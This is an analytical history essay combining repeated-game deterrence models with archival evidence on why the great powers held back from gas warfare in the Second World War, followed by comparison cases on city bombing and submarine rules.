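| 5 periods | 3% | 27% | 81% |
| 10 periods | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Permanent | 1% | 11% | 33% |

If the weapon gives its first user only a small advantage, five periods of retaliation are enough to deter its use, even when the enemy detects just one violation in 30. When the advantage is large, temporary retaliation deters only if detection is very good. Permanent but milder retaliation also requires better detection. When T is 5, taking away one point per period instead of two raises the necessary detection chance from 11% to 22%.

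The most famous forgiving strategy is tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did last. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, the first against 14 other programs and the second against 62. In the tournaments, however, every program received accurate information about its opponent's last move, and Axelrod lists uncertainty about that move among the things the basic model leaves out. Tit for tat works badly under this uncertainty. If one country wrongly believes that the other has attacked and retaliates once, the other retaliates in turn, and the two alternate attacks until one of them makes another mistake or abandons the rule.

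Soldiers in the trenches often retaliated with more than they had received. One British officer wrote that the Germans sent back three rifle grenades for every one fired at them. Axelrod thinks these exchanges usually died down because the side that had started them could choose not to escalate further, and because many shots missed. Talking also helped. After a German salvo landed during a quiet spell, a German soldier climbed onto the parapet and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". An apology lets the other side treat an attack as an accident, but a deliberate violator would also apologise.

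Theory also provides a case against mild retaliation. A mild threat can deter as much as a severe one only if it is carried out on weaker evidence, which means punishing the innocent more often. The economist David Pearce, in a 1992 passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), concludes that combining a wider trigger with a milder punishment is generally less efficient, because the wider trigger distinguishes good behaviour from bad less accurately. This favours severe retaliation carried out only on very strong evidence. The argument is convincing for cartels, which can recover from a price war and can learn from experience how often demand falls. It is weaker for weapons, because governments have little idea how often they will be wrong and cannot undo the deaths caused by severe retaliation made in error.

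Proportion depends on the type of weapon as well as the amount of damage. In passages from *Arms and Influence* reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), the economist Thomas Schelling observes that states tend to answer an offence "in the same currency", for example by restricting the diplomats of a state that has restricted theirs. He compares this to a farmer tying a dead chicken around the neck of the dog that killed it. Retaliation in kind makes clear which act the retaliator objects to, and so which act the enemy has to stop. If a state answered a gas attack by invading somewhere else, the enemy might not see the connection.

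### Why "no gas" works better than "some gas"

In the model, both countries know exactly what counts as a violation, but enemies at war can seldom meet to define one. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers how people settle on a limit when they cannot talk. In an informal experiment, pairs of players acted as rival commanders. Each had to draw a boundary on a map without consulting the other, and their troops would clash unless the two lines matched. Most of the players drew the line along the only river, while the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

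The river was a focal point because each player could expect the other to think of it, whether or not it was a fair boundary. Schelling gives the non-use of gas in the Second World War as another example. "No gas" is a simple rule because it avoids the questions that "some gas" would raise about how much, where and in what circumstances. Enemies could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer to one side or the other. But each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and if they guessed wrong, they might not have agreed on any limit.

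A focal point also makes the threat of a complete breakdown more believable. Schelling argues that countries may keep to a limit because, once they have broken it, they cannot be sure of finding a new one in time. A government considering a single gas shell has to consider that there may be no obvious stopping place after it. But this also makes forgiveness harder, because after a few shells "no gas" no longer describes what is happening, and the two sides have to restore that limit while they are still fighting.

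Agreements help by making one limit more prominent than the rest. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling says that the Geneva Protocol gave the European powers an agreement they could keep if they wanted to, with reciprocity as the penalty for breaking it, though it did not by itself explain why they held back. Even the United States, which had not joined, could adopt that rule or have none. The enemy does not have to accept a limit formally. Schelling imagines two people in a plane, one of whom remarks that if he ever had to find somebody on the ground below, he would head for the highest hill. If they later parachute out separately, both will go to the hill, even if the other thought the idea was stupid. A unilateral pledge not to use a weapon first can work the same way, provided the enemy hears it and understands what it covers.

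Simplicity can conflict with the need to keep temptation low. Green and Porter note that the most profitable self-enforcing cartel gives up some profit in normal times so that it needs fewer and shorter price wars. A weapons agreement could do the equivalent by allowing the most valuable uses and banning the rest, which would bring T closer to R. But such a "some gas" rule would be harder to agree on and to recognise in battle. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the United States and the Soviet Union kept treaties with complicated rules. Those treaties, though, had only two essential parties and mostly governed what the two countries built and deployed in peacetime.

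### First strikes and unequal replies

So far a violation has not affected the victim's ability to reply. Suppose instead that the first attack destroys part of the enemy's stocks or kills many of the troops trained to use them, so that the attacker gets 2 points in each later period of mutual use instead of 1. When T is 5, the chance of detection needed to deter the attack is then 22%, the same as if the victim had chosen a milder reply. If the attacker can expect 3 points or more per period, no chance of detection will deter it, because it would do at least as well in the war that followed as under restraint.

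The possibility of a crippling first strike can also lead a country to attack when it would rather hold back. Dasdan recalls the political scientist Robert Jervis's description of some arms races, in which a state prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from others, but arms once it stops expecting it. Neither side has to be greedy for restraint to fail. It is enough that each suspects that the other is preparing to attack and that whoever waits will suffer badly.

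By 1960 this worry had changed ideas about arms control. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) traced much of the change to a new interest in safeguards against surprise attack. In *The strategy of conflict*, he argues that thinking about surprise can reverse the usual case for disarmament. A limit on missiles must leave each side with enough to deliver a punishing reply after an enemy's first strike. If a treaty reduces both arsenals below that level, it could make an attack more attractive.

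The condition for restraint has to hold for each country separately, given that country's own payoffs. If one side cannot reply in kind, the other can go on using the weapon alone, even if the weaker side is thoroughly deterred. Protection can strengthen or weaken restraint. Good gas masks reduce what the enemy would gain by attacking, but they also reduce what their owner has to fear from a reply. If only one side has them, that side may be more willing to use chemical weapons first.

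Exposure to retaliation also differs within a country. Axelrod notes that artillerymen in the First World War were much less vulnerable to enemy reprisals than the infantry in front of them, and so had less interest in keeping the peace. The infantry treated the artillery's forward observers with great care, and a German gunner recalled infantrymen sharing any delicacies they could spare. A national threat of retaliation is weaker if the people who choose to use a weapon would not face the retaliation themselves.

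### More than two countries

With more countries, Dasdan's condition has to hold for every one of them, so restraint is only as strong as the commitment of the country with the most to gain or the least to lose. The risk of a false alarm also grows. If each of five countries has an independent 2% chance per period of setting off a false alarm, and any alarm ends restraint for everyone, the chance that restraint lasts 50 periods is below 1%. It would be 36% if the risk for the whole group were 2% per period.

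One remedy is to retaliate only against the country responsible. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel cannot do this, because they can't tell from a low price who cheated, and a price war hurts them all. Countries can do it if they can identify the attacker. Britain took this approach in its reservation, but the clause on allies partly undid the benefit, since one country's violation, or a false report of one, could end Britain's promise to that country's allies.

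### The last months of a war

If both countries knew that the war would end after exactly 50 periods, restraint would be impossible in the simple model. In the 50th period, neither would have to fear later retaliation, so both would use the weapon. Knowing this, neither would have a reason to hold back in the 49th, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Axelrod points out that this argument fails if nobody knows which period will be the last, which is the usual situation in war.

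Even so, the future counts for less as the end approaches. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance of detection needed to maintain restraint rises from 1% to 10% when T is 3.2, and from 11% to 100% when T is 5. When T is 9 and d is 0.5, no chance of detection is high enough. A threat that has worked for years can therefore stop working within weeks, even if neither side's weapons have changed.

The danger may begin before either side is desperate. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) explains that when players can see each other's moves, they don't need to know exactly how much the others value the future, as long as everyone knows that all of them value it above the threshold needed for cooperation. Late in a war, countries may not know even that about each other. According to *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014), a player who values the future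 enough to cooperate has reason to defect first if it thinks the other player probably doesn't. A winning country that would be content to finish the war without gas might use it because it expects its losing enemy to do so at any moment.

The main counterargument is that a losing government may still care about what happens after the war. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes unconditional surrender from "unconditional extermination". After the war turned against Germany, Italy and Japan, they could no longer win, but they could still make victory harder for the Allies, which gave them something to bargain with. The victors could also make the peace better or worse for the losers. As long as a losing government cares about the terms of the peace, it has a reason not to provoke the enemy with a last-minute gas attack. A leader who expects to die whatever happens has much less reason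 to hold back, although the officers who would have to carry out the order may still hope to survive.

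## Archival evidence on why gas went unused between the great powers

Germany did not use gas against the Allied armies even in early 1945, when it was losing the war, Hitler had no future after a defeat, and German depots held nerve agents that the Allies had never heard of. In theory, restraint should fail under these conditions. Germany's reasons are harder to establish than those of Britain and the United States, which historians working in Western archives have explained fairly well. Marion Girard Dorsey's *Holding Their Breath* (2023), one of the most recent of these studies, also covers Canada.

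A shortage of gas mattered mainly in the first years. Weekly's *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare* (1988) reports that Britain began the war with a small quantity of mustard gas and had enough to retaliate effectively by December 1941. The United States opened 13 new plants within three years. In *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985), the historian Barton Bernstein writes that the United States produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany 70,000, Britain 40,000 and Japan 7,500. An advance notice of the article in American Heritage puts the American figure at 146,000. Weekly also puts German factories' capacity at up to 12,000 tons a month by mid-1943. If that is right, they must have run far below capacity, because six months at that rate would have matched Bernstein's total for Germany.

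### Warnings on behalf of allies

Soon after Pearl Harbor, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, proposed that the United States publicly promise to observe the Geneva Protocol even though it was not a party. The navy secretary, Frank Knox, agreed. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought a statement would start a political argument at home, slow the production of gas and make the country look weak. He wrote that only fear of retaliation would deter Germany and Japan, and that the best policy was "to keep our mouths tight shut". The United States made no public statement on gas for about six months.

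Britain made the first commitment, on behalf of the Soviet Union. In March 1942 the Soviet ambassador told Churchill of signs that Germany might use gas in its spring offensive. Churchill promised Stalin in a secret message that Britain would treat gas used against Russia "exactly as if it was directed against ourselves". Stalin asked Britain to extend the promise to a gas attack by Finland and to announce it publicly, and he offered to make a similar announcement on Britain's behalf, according to a catalogue summary of his reply by the Churchill Archives Centre (1942). Another entry in the catalogue shows that on 9 April Churchill agreed to warn both Germany and Finland in early May and offered to send the Soviet Union mustard gas.

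Phillips (2022), in *Eighty years ago the British risk compromising Ultra intelligence*, attributes the public warning to a decoded German message that ambiguously suggested a gas attack might be in preparation. Stalin's request must also have influenced Churchill. He made the threat without firm evidence, though he would want such evidence before carrying it out.

Churchill gave the warning in a broadcast on 10 May, published as *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Broadcast Report on the War* (1942). Britain would not use gas "unless it is used first by the Germans", but it would treat "the unprovoked use of poison gas against our Russian ally" as an attack on itself. If Britain was "satisfied that this new outrage has been committed by Hitler", it would carry gas warfare "far and wide against military objectives in Germany".

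In the broadcast, Churchill publicly committed to what the 1930 reservation had only permitted. He did not mention Finland, despite what he had told Stalin a month earlier.

German radio said nothing for 24 hours, then announced that Germany would keep its pledge from the outbreak of war not to use gas unless the enemy used it first, according to the Otago Daily Times of April 1943. Both governments thus publicly restated the same rule within about a day of each other.

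Roosevelt's first warning followed on 5 June 1942 and concerned Japan. In his *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, he said that authoritative reports showed Japanese forces using gas in China. If Japan "persists in this inhuman form of warfare" against China or any other ally, the United States would regard it "as though taken against the United States" and would reply "in kind and in full measure". When reporters asked about Europe, he said he had received reports of gas there but they were not yet authoritative, according to the Evening Post's *Use of Poison Gas in Europe* (1942).

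Taken literally, the word "persists" committed the United States to retaliate if the attacks in China continued. Reports of attacks continued, but the United States did not retaliate. Roosevelt and his advisers treated the incidents as the work of local commanders, according to American Heritage. Dorsey argues that the Allies needed solid knowledge that an enemy had adopted gas as an approved tactic before retaliating, according to the historian Richard Overy's 2024 review of *Holding Their Breath* in EuropeNow. Neither Roosevelt's warning nor the British reservation set so high a standard. This standard made an accidental gas war less likely, but it also let an enemy use some gas without suffering the promised retaliation.

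Britain repeated its warning to Germany on 22 April 1943, after Moscow reported capturing documents about German preparations. It now threatened "the fullest possible use of this process of war" (*Poison gas*, The Pittsburgh Press, 1943). Roosevelt thought at first that a statement of his own "would serve no useful purpose", according to a State Department note (Dunn, *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, 1943).

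Six weeks later Roosevelt changed his mind, and on 8 June 1943 he said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons and that the United States would "under no circumstances" use them "unless they are first used by our enemies". A press report in Utah Digital Newspapers called this his third warning in twelve months. The warning covered gas used against any of the United Nations, as the Allies called themselves, and threatened "terrible consequences" for the enemy's munitions centres and seaports.

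Berlin radio denied that the Axis intended to use gas and said the "Anglo-Saxons" always wanted an alibi for using forbidden weapons, according to Papers Past's *German Repudiation*. This was propaganda, but a government that is about to use gas first and wants to blame the enemy might issue much the same warning as one that hopes never to use it.

The promises protected allied states and their forces. When campaigners asked Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped murdering Europe's Jews, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the matter was outside their responsibility.

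### British plans in 1940 and 1944

In June 1940, with France collapsing, Sir John Dill, the head of the British army, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops as they landed on British beaches. Germany had not used gas, so this would have broken Britain's promise not to use it first. Members of Dill's staff objected that Britain would lose its moral standing, and one of them thought people might begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill agreed with Dill and wrote at the end of the month that Britain need not wait for Germany to use gas.

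The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* describes many of Britain's military chiefs as appalled by Churchill's willingness to use gas first, but Dill's proposal shows that not all of them opposed it. Nobody had to make the final decision because the Germans did not invade. Britain might have decided against using gas at the last moment, but its prime minister and the head of its army were ready to break the commitment, knowing that Germany could bomb British cities with gas in return.

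Churchill returned to the subject in the summer of 1944, after German V-1 flying bombs had killed 2,700 people in Britain. His planning staff had advised against using gas. On 6 July he told the Chiefs of Staff to reconsider and asked for "a cold-blooded calculation" of how Britain would benefit from using gas, mainly mustard. He would use it only if it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. He thought it was absurd to worry about morality when everybody had used gas in the last war and now bombed cities, which had been considered forbidden then.

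The Chiefs of Staff took the request seriously and worked out a possible attack. British and American bombers could drop phosgene on 20 German cities, or mustard gas on 60. But the Chiefs recommended against it. They thought gas would not be decisive, and that the aircraft would be more effective bombing industry and cities as they already were. In France it might help the Allies break through the German lines, but it could also slow their advance and turn the local population against them. Germany would probably retaliate against London, and perhaps against Allied prisoners of war.

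Britain could drop far more gas on Germany than Germany could on Britain, but General Ismay, Churchill's chief military assistant, argued that a dictatorship could control a gassed population more easily than a democracy could. He added that the British public might resent its own government for bringing on the suffering.

Churchill was "not at all convinced by this negative report", but he gave way, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He had asked for a calculation without morality, so the lack of moral arguments in the reply is weak evidence of what his officers felt. He evidently suspected them of using military objections to hide moral ones, since he had already asked for sensible people, rather than "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", to study the question.

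Churchill's planners also considered anthrax, the only biological agent they thought could make a material difference before the end of 1945. Britain depended on American supplies, which would not be adequate until well into that year. Bernstein thinks Churchill might have been tempted to use it if there had been enough.

### What Germany believed about its enemies

Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist working on insecticides, found the first nerve agent, tabun, in 1936. The far more toxic sarin followed in 1938. Both could kill through the skin as well as the lungs, so a gas mask was not enough. Weekly notes that the Allies learned of them only in April 1945, when they captured German munitions. Germany therefore had a large advantage for most of the war, but its leaders seem not to have known it.

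In May 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, what the Allies could produce. Ambros answered that they could make more mustard gas than Germany. He also believed that they knew about the nerve agent tabun, because its basic chemistry had appeared in publications and patents, and that they could probably make more of that too. Wartime secrecy about American insecticide research seemed to confirm this, but the Allies had no nerve agents.

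Ambros gave this account after the war as a defendant at Nuremberg, where he had an obvious interest in appearing to have discouraged the use of nerve gas. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, was also on trial when he testified that Joseph Goebbels, Martin Bormann and Robert Ley had wanted to use the new agents late in the war. Speer said that sensible army officers thought the idea insane, because the Allies controlled the air and German cities had no protection against gas.

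Legro finds that fear of Allied retaliation influenced at least the German armed forces, and by 1944 the Allies could bomb Germany almost at will. Germany also had other reasons for restraint. The New Republic's *Poison Gas in War*, written during the war, pointed out that mustard gas would have slowed the Germans' own advance into Russia, and that cold weather reduces its effect. Hitler himself had been gassed in 1918, and Bernstein thinks the memory probably affected his decision.

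These military objections had lost much of their force by June 1944, when Germany was defending the French coast against a seaborne invasion. An American chemical warfare expert concluded after the war that German gas could have delayed the landings by six months. If so, Germany gave up a large advantage, and fear of retaliation is the most plausible reason. Part of that fear rested on the mistaken belief that the Allies also had nerve agents. Mustard gas and phosgene dropped on German cities would have been terrible enough, but German leaders might have judged the risk differently if they had known that only they had nerve agents. Overy complains that historians still know too little about Axis thinking, and that gap matters most for explaining why Germany held back.

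### Bari, December 1943

On 2 December 1943 German aircraft bombed the crowded harbour of Bari, in southern Italy. One of the ships they hit was carrying 100 tons of American mustard gas bombs, which the Allies had brought in case Germany used gas first. The ship blew up, and mustard gas mixed with the oil on the water and drifted over the town in the smoke. Weekly gives the reported casualties from the gas as 83 dead and 617 injured.

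The cargo was secret, and the men aboard who knew about it had died. Nobody had told the hospital doctors what they were dealing with, so they left survivors in oily, contaminated clothes. An American army doctor, Stewart Alexander, identified mustard gas as the cause. The Germans were the obvious suspects because the victims had fallen ill after a German air raid, but a piece of an American bomb casing from the harbour helped to show that the Germans had not dropped the gas.

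The Allies had promised massive retaliation for a gas attack, and one seemed to have happened. They did not retaliate, and no evidence suggests that they came close. Senior officers could find out that the ship had carried gas, and an army that wanted proof that the enemy had approved gas as a tactic would not retaliate over one raid. The result might have been different if the ship's papers had been lost, or if Churchill had been looking for an excuse to retaliate.

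Germany might also have attacked first by mistake, if its leaders had learned that the Allies had shipped mustard gas to Italy and concluded that the Allies were about to use it. Overy notes that Dorsey describes this fear of provoking a pre-emptive attack as a general problem in preparing to retaliate, and that the Western Allies tried hard to hide the accident at Bari. But too many people had seen the victims for it to stay secret. In February 1944 the American chiefs of staff admitted the accident and repeated that the United States would use gas only in retaliation.

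A German shell caused a similar scare at Anzio, near Rome, when it hit an American dump of gas shells and the gas drifted towards the German lines. The American commander quickly got a message to his German counterpart and convinced him that it was an accident. Weekly takes this story from a 1968 conference volume, so the details may not be reliable. If it is broadly true, direct communication kept the Germans from treating an accident as a violation. At Bari, by contrast, the Allies had relied on secrecy, which delayed treatment and made the cause harder to establish.

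### American plans against Japan

American forces lost more than 3,400 men killed and wounded in four days at the Pacific island of Tarawa in November 1943. The next month Major General William Porter, who led the army's Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to start using gas against Japan. He argued that Japan could not retaliate because the United States controlled the air, and that gas would shorten the war and save American lives.

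Major General Thomas Handy, of the army's Operations Division, turned him down. Handy did not dispute that gas might help in the Pacific, but he did not want American use there to give Germany "an excuse" to use gas against the difficult landing the Allies were about to attempt in France.

In early 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, considered using gas before the invasion of Okinawa. He thought it would keep Japanese troops in masks for about a week and leave them too weak to resist effectively. Marshall later said the main obstacle was Britain, which feared that Germany might reply with gas in the last weeks of the war in Europe. Bernstein found no evidence that Marshall raised the plan with Roosevelt, so we cannot say whether the president would have kept his pledge.

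Germany's surrender on 8 May removed this objection, and several senior officers soon argued for gas. General Joseph Stilwell wrote that the United States was "not bound in any way not to use it" and could avoid disgrace by attacking only military targets. At a meeting with Stimson on 29 May, Marshall proposed using gas, perhaps mustard, against pockets of Japanese soldiers who refused to surrender, arguing that it was no more inhumane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason to rule out any kind of gas against Japan itself.

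In June, the Operations Division set out the case for using gas against Japan. The United States had made about 18 times as much gas as Japan. Japan could no longer deliver gas against American troops outside its main islands, though it might retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. About 75 percent of Americans opposed using gas first in late 1943, but by mid-1945 close to 40 percent supported it, and the planners thought that "a program of education" would win over more.

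Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, was the only top military adviser to object in writing. On 20 June he reminded Marshall that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out using gas first. Leahy had told Roosevelt a year earlier that gas and germ warfare "would violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". The heads of the navy and the army air forces left no reply, but the navy trusted in bombing and blockade, and the air forces had already rejected a proposal to spray mustard gas on Japanese rice fields because they thought the planes could do more damage elsewhere.

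Marshall apparently never took the plan to President Truman. A briefing paper for the Potsdam Conference in July said that a decision to use gas would have to come from the highest level because America's allies might object. Japan surrendered in August, after the atomic bombings and the Soviet declaration of war, and Truman never had to choose. This is therefore not a case in which the United States considered gas and decided against it.

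A government that has promised to use gas only in reply can escape the promise by inventing an enemy attack, and conditional promises in general share this weakness. An American army report warned that such a "framed incident" would probably not stay secret for long. That objection was practical, so a government with better control over the evidence might have decided differently.

### Four explanations

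Historians and political scientists have offered four main explanations for restraint. They overlap, but each implies that governments would have used gas under different circumstances.

| Explanation | What held governments back | When they should have used gas |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy could reply in kind | When the enemy could not reply |
| Military culture and unreadiness | Armed forces disliked gas or had not prepared to use it | When commanders had enough gas and wanted to use it |
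| Norm | Leaders and the public thought gas illegitimate | Seldom, even when it looked useful |
| Coalition politics | Allies who would suffer the reply objected | When a country fought alone or its allies were safe |

The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon examined the deterrence explanation in *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (1984). Weekly ranks fear of retaliation as the most effective restraint of the war and law as the least. The documents partly support this ranking. Handy and the British chiefs cited retaliation, and pressure in Washington to use gas grew within weeks of Germany's surrender.

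Deterrence explains Britain in 1940 less well. Churchill and Dill were willing to use gas on an enemy that could reply in kind, because they feared losing the war more than they feared being gassed. Deterrence also does not easily explain American restraint toward Japan in 1945, since by then Japan could do little to retaliate. The war ended before anyone could know whether the United States would have used gas.

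Overy argues that deterrence alone doesn't explain why governments refrained from using gas. They also feared retaliation for bombing, but they bombed each other's cities anyway.

Leaders can also hold back because of fears that have little to do with an enemy's threats, which Michaels (2024) calls self-deterrence in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*. The British chiefs' worry about losing the support of French civilians is an example. Ismay's argument fits only partly, because it depended on German retaliation but was mainly about how the British public would react to its own government.

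In his work on restraint in the Second World War, Legro argues that a military organisation's beliefs about how to fight shape which weapons it prepares and recommends. This fits well with the British debate of 1944, in which a civilian leader wanted to use gas and officers committed to bombing did not. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, thought that "hit for hit and pound for pound" no gas was as effective as high explosive. According to The New York Review of Books, many professional officers found gas troublesome because it went wherever the wind took it, and indecisive because masks and clothing could protect soldiers from it.

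The US Army fits this explanation much less well. Its Chemical Warfare Service grew from about 500 soldiers in the mid-1930s to more than 60,000 employees in 1942, and by 1945 the army's most senior general, George Marshall, wanted to use gas. In *Poison Gas*, a reply to a reader, Bernstein suggests that practical difficulties may have deterred some commanders but did not seem to worry Marshall or MacArthur, perhaps because they planned to drop the gas from aircraft well before their own troops attacked. Military culture can change quickly when casualties rise, so it is probably a weaker restraint late in a long war.

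The political scientist Richard Price argues that a norm against gas had set it apart from other weapons, which helps explain why governments feared it and prepared for it as they did. Price's explanation is a better answer to Overy's question about bombing than deterrence is. It also fits the evidence that Roosevelt and Leahy objected to gas on principle, and that in 1943 most of the public still opposed using it first.

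Leaders repeatedly considered using gas during the Second World War, so the norm against it was not a taboo in the strict sense, which would have kept them from giving it much thought. Churchill mocked the idea of a taboo, and Marshall compared gas with flamethrowers. The norm seems to have raised the standard of justification. Supporters of gas had to show that it would save the country, shorten the war or spare many lives, and Marshall could show only that it would be useful. Archives probably understate the norm's effect, since an officer who would never consider using gas does not write a plan for it. They may also overstate it, because officials sometimes give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

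Moon's later article, *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* (1996), argues that the alliance controlled and shaped American gas policy. In the First World War the Allied armies had fought largely independently, and in the 1930s American officers could assume that they would decide for themselves whether to use gas. But by 1943 Handy was rejecting gas in the Pacific because of its possible consequences in Europe. Even Churchill noted in 1944 that he would have to persuade Stalin and Roosevelt before using it.

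This explanation also accounts for some of the timing. Britain was most willing to break its promise in 1940, when it had no great-power ally to consult, and American support for gas grew when Britain no longer had to fear German retaliation. It explains very little about Germany's restraint, since Germany paid less attention to its allies' wishes. A coalition can also make a gas war more likely. The Allies had promised to protect each other, so an attack on one could bring in the rest.

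Deterrence and coalition politics together best explain the Western Allies' restraint between 1942 and early 1945, because American generals were often deterred by the threat of retaliation against an ally's cities or beaches. Restraint looks more fragile before and after those years, and luck played a part. These judgements rest on a handful of episodes in one war, with the same leaders and enemies, and the possible causes usually all favoured restraint. Archives cannot show what would have happened if one cause had been missing.

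### What the Protocol added

The clearest sign of the treaty's influence comes from a dispute about white phosphorus, which is not normally thought of as gas. It makes smoke and starts fires but also burns people. Shortly before the Normandy landings, General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander, decided to use it. British military chiefs worried that using it mainly against soldiers might violate the Protocol and provoke German gas attacks. Eisenhower, whose country was not a party to the Protocol, refused to reconsider. By the time the question reached Churchill on 21 June, the first assault was over.

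The treaty affected what British officers worried about, even in their most important operation of the war. They worried partly about the law and partly that Germany might treat what they considered an ordinary weapon as a violation. These concerns did not prevent the use of phosphorus, and Germany did not respond with gas.

The missing American ratification also mattered. Trefz writes in *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare Part IV* that in 1938 the American war plan against Japan authorised toxic gas from the start of hostilities. The Chemical Warfare Service reminded readers of its journal, the Chemical Warfare Bulletin, that the United States was party to no treaty against gas, and Stilwell used the same argument in 1945. American advocates of first use had to overcome only their president's policy, whereas British advocates had to propose breaking a promise to other states.

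Roosevelt's policy nevertheless owed something to the Protocol. His phrase about the opinion of civilised mankind closely follows its opening, which says that the civilised world has justly condemned gas. The Protocol had also given Germany and Britain an obvious rule to coordinate on, "no gas", which they confirmed to each other in 1939 and again in 1942.

The treaty seems to have done little to stop a leader who thought gas was necessary. Overy concludes that Britain and the United States hesitated to use gas partly because of world opinion, but might have used it if they had thought it necessary. American restraint depended heavily on Roosevelt's public pledge, which Truman could have withdrawn. Bernstein thinks Truman might have withdrawn it if the war against Japan had continued into the winter and casualties had kept rising.

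## Comparison cases, from failed restraints to wars in which gas was used

When Britain and France went to war in September 1939, they jointly promised to bomb only military targets, to follow the rules protecting merchant ships from submarines, and to observe the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas. They reserved the right to act otherwise if Germany ignored these limits. By the end of 1940 both sides had abandoned the first two limits, but the ban on gas held until the end of the war. All three promises carried the same condition, so the condition cannot explain why only the ban on gas held.

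### City bombing

Lawyers drafted rules for bombing in 1923, but no government formally adopted them. The draft prohibited airmen from attacking a military target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately, but near the front line it allowed them to weigh the target's importance against the danger to civilians. Scharre and Lamberth think rules like these were too complicated to hold in wartime. Factories, ports and railway stations stood in or near cities, and bombs seldom landed where the crews aimed them.

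On 1 September 1939 Roosevelt asked European governments to promise not to bomb civilians or "unfortified cities", provided their opponents observed the same rules. Britain and France accepted on those terms. In a reply quoted in *Air Bombing*, a newspaper report from that week, Hitler agreed "unconditionally" and said he had already ordered his air force to attack only military targets. But according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939), he had warned in a speech to the German parliament on 1 September that an enemy who took advantage of this order would get an answer that would "deprive him of hearing and sight".

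German aircraft were already bombing Poland when Hitler replied to Roosevelt. A British minister later told Parliament that they had attacked Warsaw six times on 1 September, two days before the reply (Hansard, 1943). Germany argued that the law protected only undefended cities and that Warsaw had defences. By mid-September it had announced that it would also bomb open towns in Poland. In *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, Roosevelt (1939) wrote that he was "deeply shocked". Scharre and Lamberth suspect that Germany bombed Poland mainly because Poland could hardly retaliate. The Polish air force managed only one raid on Germany, against a factory in Ohlau.

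Taken literally, Roosevelt's condition released Britain and France as soon as Germany bombed Polish civilians, but they still did not bomb German cities. Legro (1994) reports in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that Churchill still opposed unrestricted bombing on 7 May 1940 because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. Britain later showed similar restraint over gas, when Japan's attacks in China arguably released it from its promise to Germany.

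Secrecy made the limit on bombing even harder to see. In September 1939 Britain told the United States in confidence what it had ordered its bomber commanders to do, and asked Washington not to publicize the orders. Britain may have had sound military reasons for this, but it meant that Germany could not know exactly what limit Britain had set.

The limit broke down in stages. On the night of 11 May 1940 British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany, possibly by accident. On 14 May German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. The next day Britain approved a bombing campaign against targets in Germany. Scharre and Lamberth treat Rotterdam as the event that changed British policy. The earlier raid suggests Britain was already moving toward such a campaign, although the inflated death toll probably made the decision easier.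 The targets were refineries, railways and factories, but the bombers were so inaccurate that they were in effect bombing cities.

Germany did not retaliate at first. One of Hitler's generals recalled that Hitler had blamed the early raids on somebody losing his head in the battle for France. When Germany began its air campaign against Britain that summer, Hitler ordered the air force to attack military targets and reserved for himself the right to order "terror attacks" in reprisal.

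On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets, aircraft factories and oil refineries about 20 miles east of London, and bombed the capital instead, killing four people. Hitler was furious and had the crews transferred to the infantry. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Hitler then threatened in a speech to "eradicate" British cities, and in September Germany began its sustained bombing of London.

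Churchill may have known that the bombs had fallen on London by mistake. Legro points out that a raid by twelve aircraft that did light damage did not look like a deliberate change of policy, and that in July Churchill had already asked for plans to bomb Berlin by 1 September. The claim that Britain had intercepted Hitler's order not to bomb London rests on one uncorroborated interview. If Churchill did know, the reciprocal promise could have given him a pretext for bombing Berlin. A government that wants to escalate can treat an accident as a violation and present its own attack as a reply.

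### Submarine rules

The limit on submarines, unlike the one on bombing, was set by treaty. The London Protocol of 1936, which both Britain and Germany had accepted, barred submarines from sinking a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. The rule came from an older law written for surface warships. Scharre and Lamberth explain that a submarine lost its concealment, its main protection, if it surfaced to give a warning, and that it had no room for the crew of a ship it sank.

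Britain's defences made the rule even harder to follow. Britain armed its merchant ships, as it had in the First World War, and even an unarmed ship could radio a submarine's position to British warships. A crew that did this was helping to fight the submarine, so the line between civilian ships and combatants was unclear before anyone fired.

Germany broke the rule on the first day of its war with Britain. On the evening of 3 September 1939, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner Athenia, and 112 people died. The submarine's captain, Lemp, claimed he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, the Athenia was not zigzagging and had its lights on, and U-30 was close enough on a clear evening to see what kind of ship it was. Hitler had ordered submarines to obey the rules, and he and the head of the navy assumed no German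 submarine could have been responsible.

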